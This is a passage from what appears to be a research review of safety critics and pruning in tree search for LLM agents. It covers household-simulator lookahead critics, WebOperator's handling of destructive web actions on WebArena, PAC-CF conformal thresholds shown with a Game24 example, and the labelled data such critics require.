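The lookahead made the agent much less useful without making it safer. Its design probably explains much of this. It picks the action with the higher safety score and ignores progress, so it can pick a harmless action over a useful one. It also has no safety threshold, so if both actions are dangerous, the agent still takes one of them. And it looks only one step ahead, while 244 of the benchmark's 321 safety conditions apply at the end of the task. For example, an open cabinet is a violation only if it is still open when the task ends. The result is evidence against this particular lookahead, but it provides little evidence about a trained critic in a deeper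 search.

Training on repaired branches worked better. The trained agent safely completed nine of 32 tasks (28%), compared with one for the untrained agent. The exact figure is uncertain because Lee and colleagues used the same 32 tasks to choose the best version of the agent. A version from slightly later in training safely completed only 16% of the tasks.

Prompted judges can also do well, as the last row shows. GPT-4o in that case reviewed the agent's behaviour and told it how to correct mistakes. However, the paper's appendix indicates that the simulator's own safety rules triggered these reviews, and a real home has no such rules.

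The GPT-4o critic's remaining failures in unfamiliar scenes seem to come mainly from safety steps that the agent skipped or could not carry out, though Lee and colleagues attribute them partly to false alarms. In their logs of the scenes with an added object, every warning before an action was correct. Of the 46 runs that still ended unsafely, 34 failed because the agent left out a clean-up step that GPT-4o had specified. In five others, the suggested repair could not be carried out, and the system fell back on the original unsafe action. Detecting a dangerous action is therefore not enough if the agent cannot find or perform a safe one.

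### Web actions that cannot be undone

An agent searching on a live website cannot try both branches if one of them deletes a file. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides web actions by what they change. Scrolling or opening a menu affects only the page on the screen. A *destructive* action changes something lasting, such as data on the server, and the agent may be unable to reverse it.

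WebOperator identifies destructive actions with hand-written rules rather than a trained critic or a prompted judge. Before a click, the rules treat links as safe, along with buttons labelled "back", "search" or "refresh". If the user is logged in, most other working buttons count as potentially destructive, as does pressing Enter after filling in a field. After the action, the program checks the requests the browser sent, because POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change data, while GET requests normally only retrieve it.

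Only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance were destructive by this second test. Dihan and colleagues accept the imprecision because better prediction would take more computation. The rules can also miss dangers. A link that cancels a subscription would pass the first check, and the second would detect the change only after it had happened.

A prompted judge does supply the other half of the evaluation, which is progress. GPT-4o writes a checklist of sub-goals and rates how far each proposed action would advance them. The search combines these ratings with the danger rules:

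1. It normally takes safe actions first and leaves destructive ones waiting in a queue.
2. It considers a destructive action when no safe one remains, when at least two destructive actions are waiting, or when the queue exceeds its limit, initially four actions.
3. After a destructive action, it discards all earlier states and makes the current page the new root of the tree.

Delaying an action is less drastic than pruning it. This suits the task because many requests, such as posting a comment, require the agent to eventually make a lasting change. A false alarm usually leads only to some extra exploration, but when the queue is too long, the program drops all but the highest-rated destructive action.

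To return to an earlier page, WebOperator opens a second browser tab, repeats the necessary steps there and compares the result with a stored record. If the two differ, it abandons the attempt. Dihan and colleagues describe this as a backup for when the danger rules fail. The check can keep the search from continuing on an outdated page, but it cannot reverse a purchase.

With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a set of realistic, self-hosted websites. Earlier tree-search agents with the same language model had completed 19% to 37%. On a subset of 155 tasks, Dihan and colleagues added the components one at a time. Plain tree search completed 51.6%, and adding destructive-action handling and faster backtracking did not change this. Adding the rules for choosing the next action, which include delaying destructive ones, then raised it to 58.7%. Those rules also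 govern when the agent stops and when it repeats itself, so the contribution of the delay is unknown. These figures measure task success, not how often the agent made changes the user did not want.

### Calibrating what a search may discard

PAC-CF, the method of Qian and colleagues, aims to limit over-pruning, which in this case means losing correct solutions rather than safe routes.

Their example comes from Game24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Starting from 4, 7, 8 and 8, a language model scores three possible first moves:

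| Move | Numbers left | Score | Can reach 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 7, 8, 12 | 82 | No |
| 8 ÷ 4 = 2 | 2, 7, 8 | 80 | No |
| 8 ÷ 8 = 1 | 1, 4, 7 | 76 | Yes: (7 − 1) × 4 |

A search that keeps the top two moves loses the puzzle at once. PAC-CF instead keeps every move whose score is close enough to the highest, and it learns from solved examples how close that has to be:

1. Run the ordinary search on a set of calibration tasks, without PAC-CF, and record the candidates and their scores at every decision.
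2. Afterwards, use a checker to mark the candidates that led to a correct solution.
3. At each decision with at least one such candidate, subtract the best score among the correct candidates from the highest score overall. In the example, the gap is 82 − 76 = 6.
4. Record the largest gap for each task.
5. Sort these gaps and choose one as the threshold. With 99 tasks and a target of 95%, it is the 95th smallest.

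If the threshold is 8, the search keeps all three moves in the example. If it is 5, the correct move is lost.

The guarantee is conformal, like the one for hazard thresholds, but it covers a whole task. For a new task from the same source, the probability is at least 95% that a correct candidate survives at every decision where the ordinary search had one. Because step 4 takes the largest gap in each task, the 5% chance of error covers all the decisions in a task together. The guarantee applies only to tasks in which the ordinary search encounters a correct candidate, and only along the path that search would have taken. Pruning can lead the search onto a different path.

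Qian and colleagues tested PAC-CF with five search methods on Game24, a block-stacking problem and a set of tool-use tasks. On average, PAC-CF reduced requests to the language model by 6% to 9%. Average performance rose by about one percentage point when each task had a limit of 100 requests, but the gain was too small to distinguish from zero at 300 or 500. On Game24, the success rate fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points. A correct path survived pruning in about 97% of Game24 tasks at the lowest limit, but the search still had to choose that path to solve the task.

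The procedure could be adapted to a safety critic. For each calibration task, the designer would find the lowest threshold that keeps at least one safe, successful plan, then choose a threshold high enough for 95% of the tasks. That threshold may exceed the one needed to limit missed hazards. Suppose catching 95% of hazards requires rejecting every action with a danger score of 0.20 or more, but keeping such a plan in 95% of tasks requires accepting scores up to 0.35. No threshold meets both targets, so the designer must improve the critic or relax one of them.

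### The data a trained critic would need

Training a critic for agents requires labelled branches. The household simulator can produce them because it has explicit safety rules and can return exactly to an earlier state, so a program can try two actions from the same starting point and label both outcomes. Lee and colleagues collected pairs that resemble the cost-critical states C-MCTS looks for, where one action is safe and another is not. They used the pairs to train the agent, but the same data could train a critic for a search tree.

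The method depends on how many hazards the data cover. When Lee and colleagues adapted it to a second household benchmark of recorded runs, it produced no training pairs for spoiled food or falls, two of the five hazard types.

Researchers can reset the websites in WebArena, but not a live shop or a company's email system. A copy of such a system would have to include the hidden data on the server and the reactions of other people to be accurate enough for labeling branches. The type of a browser request is a poor basis for these labels because it indicates that something probably changed, but not whether the change did harm. Dihan and colleagues mention WebGuard, a classifier trained to predict the risk of web actions, but it filters actions outside the search.

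None of these five papers uses violations recorded from deployed agents. Without such records, a designer cannot calibrate a threshold on the hazards the agent will meet in use. Lee and colleagues suggest that a human operator could stop a robot's unsafe action and supply a safe one for the same situation. Logs of these interventions would help, but they would not show what would have happened if nobody had stepped in. Xue and colleagues filled that gap with invented violations. False alarms are even harder to measure on a live system, because checking whether a pruned action was safe requires carrying it out.
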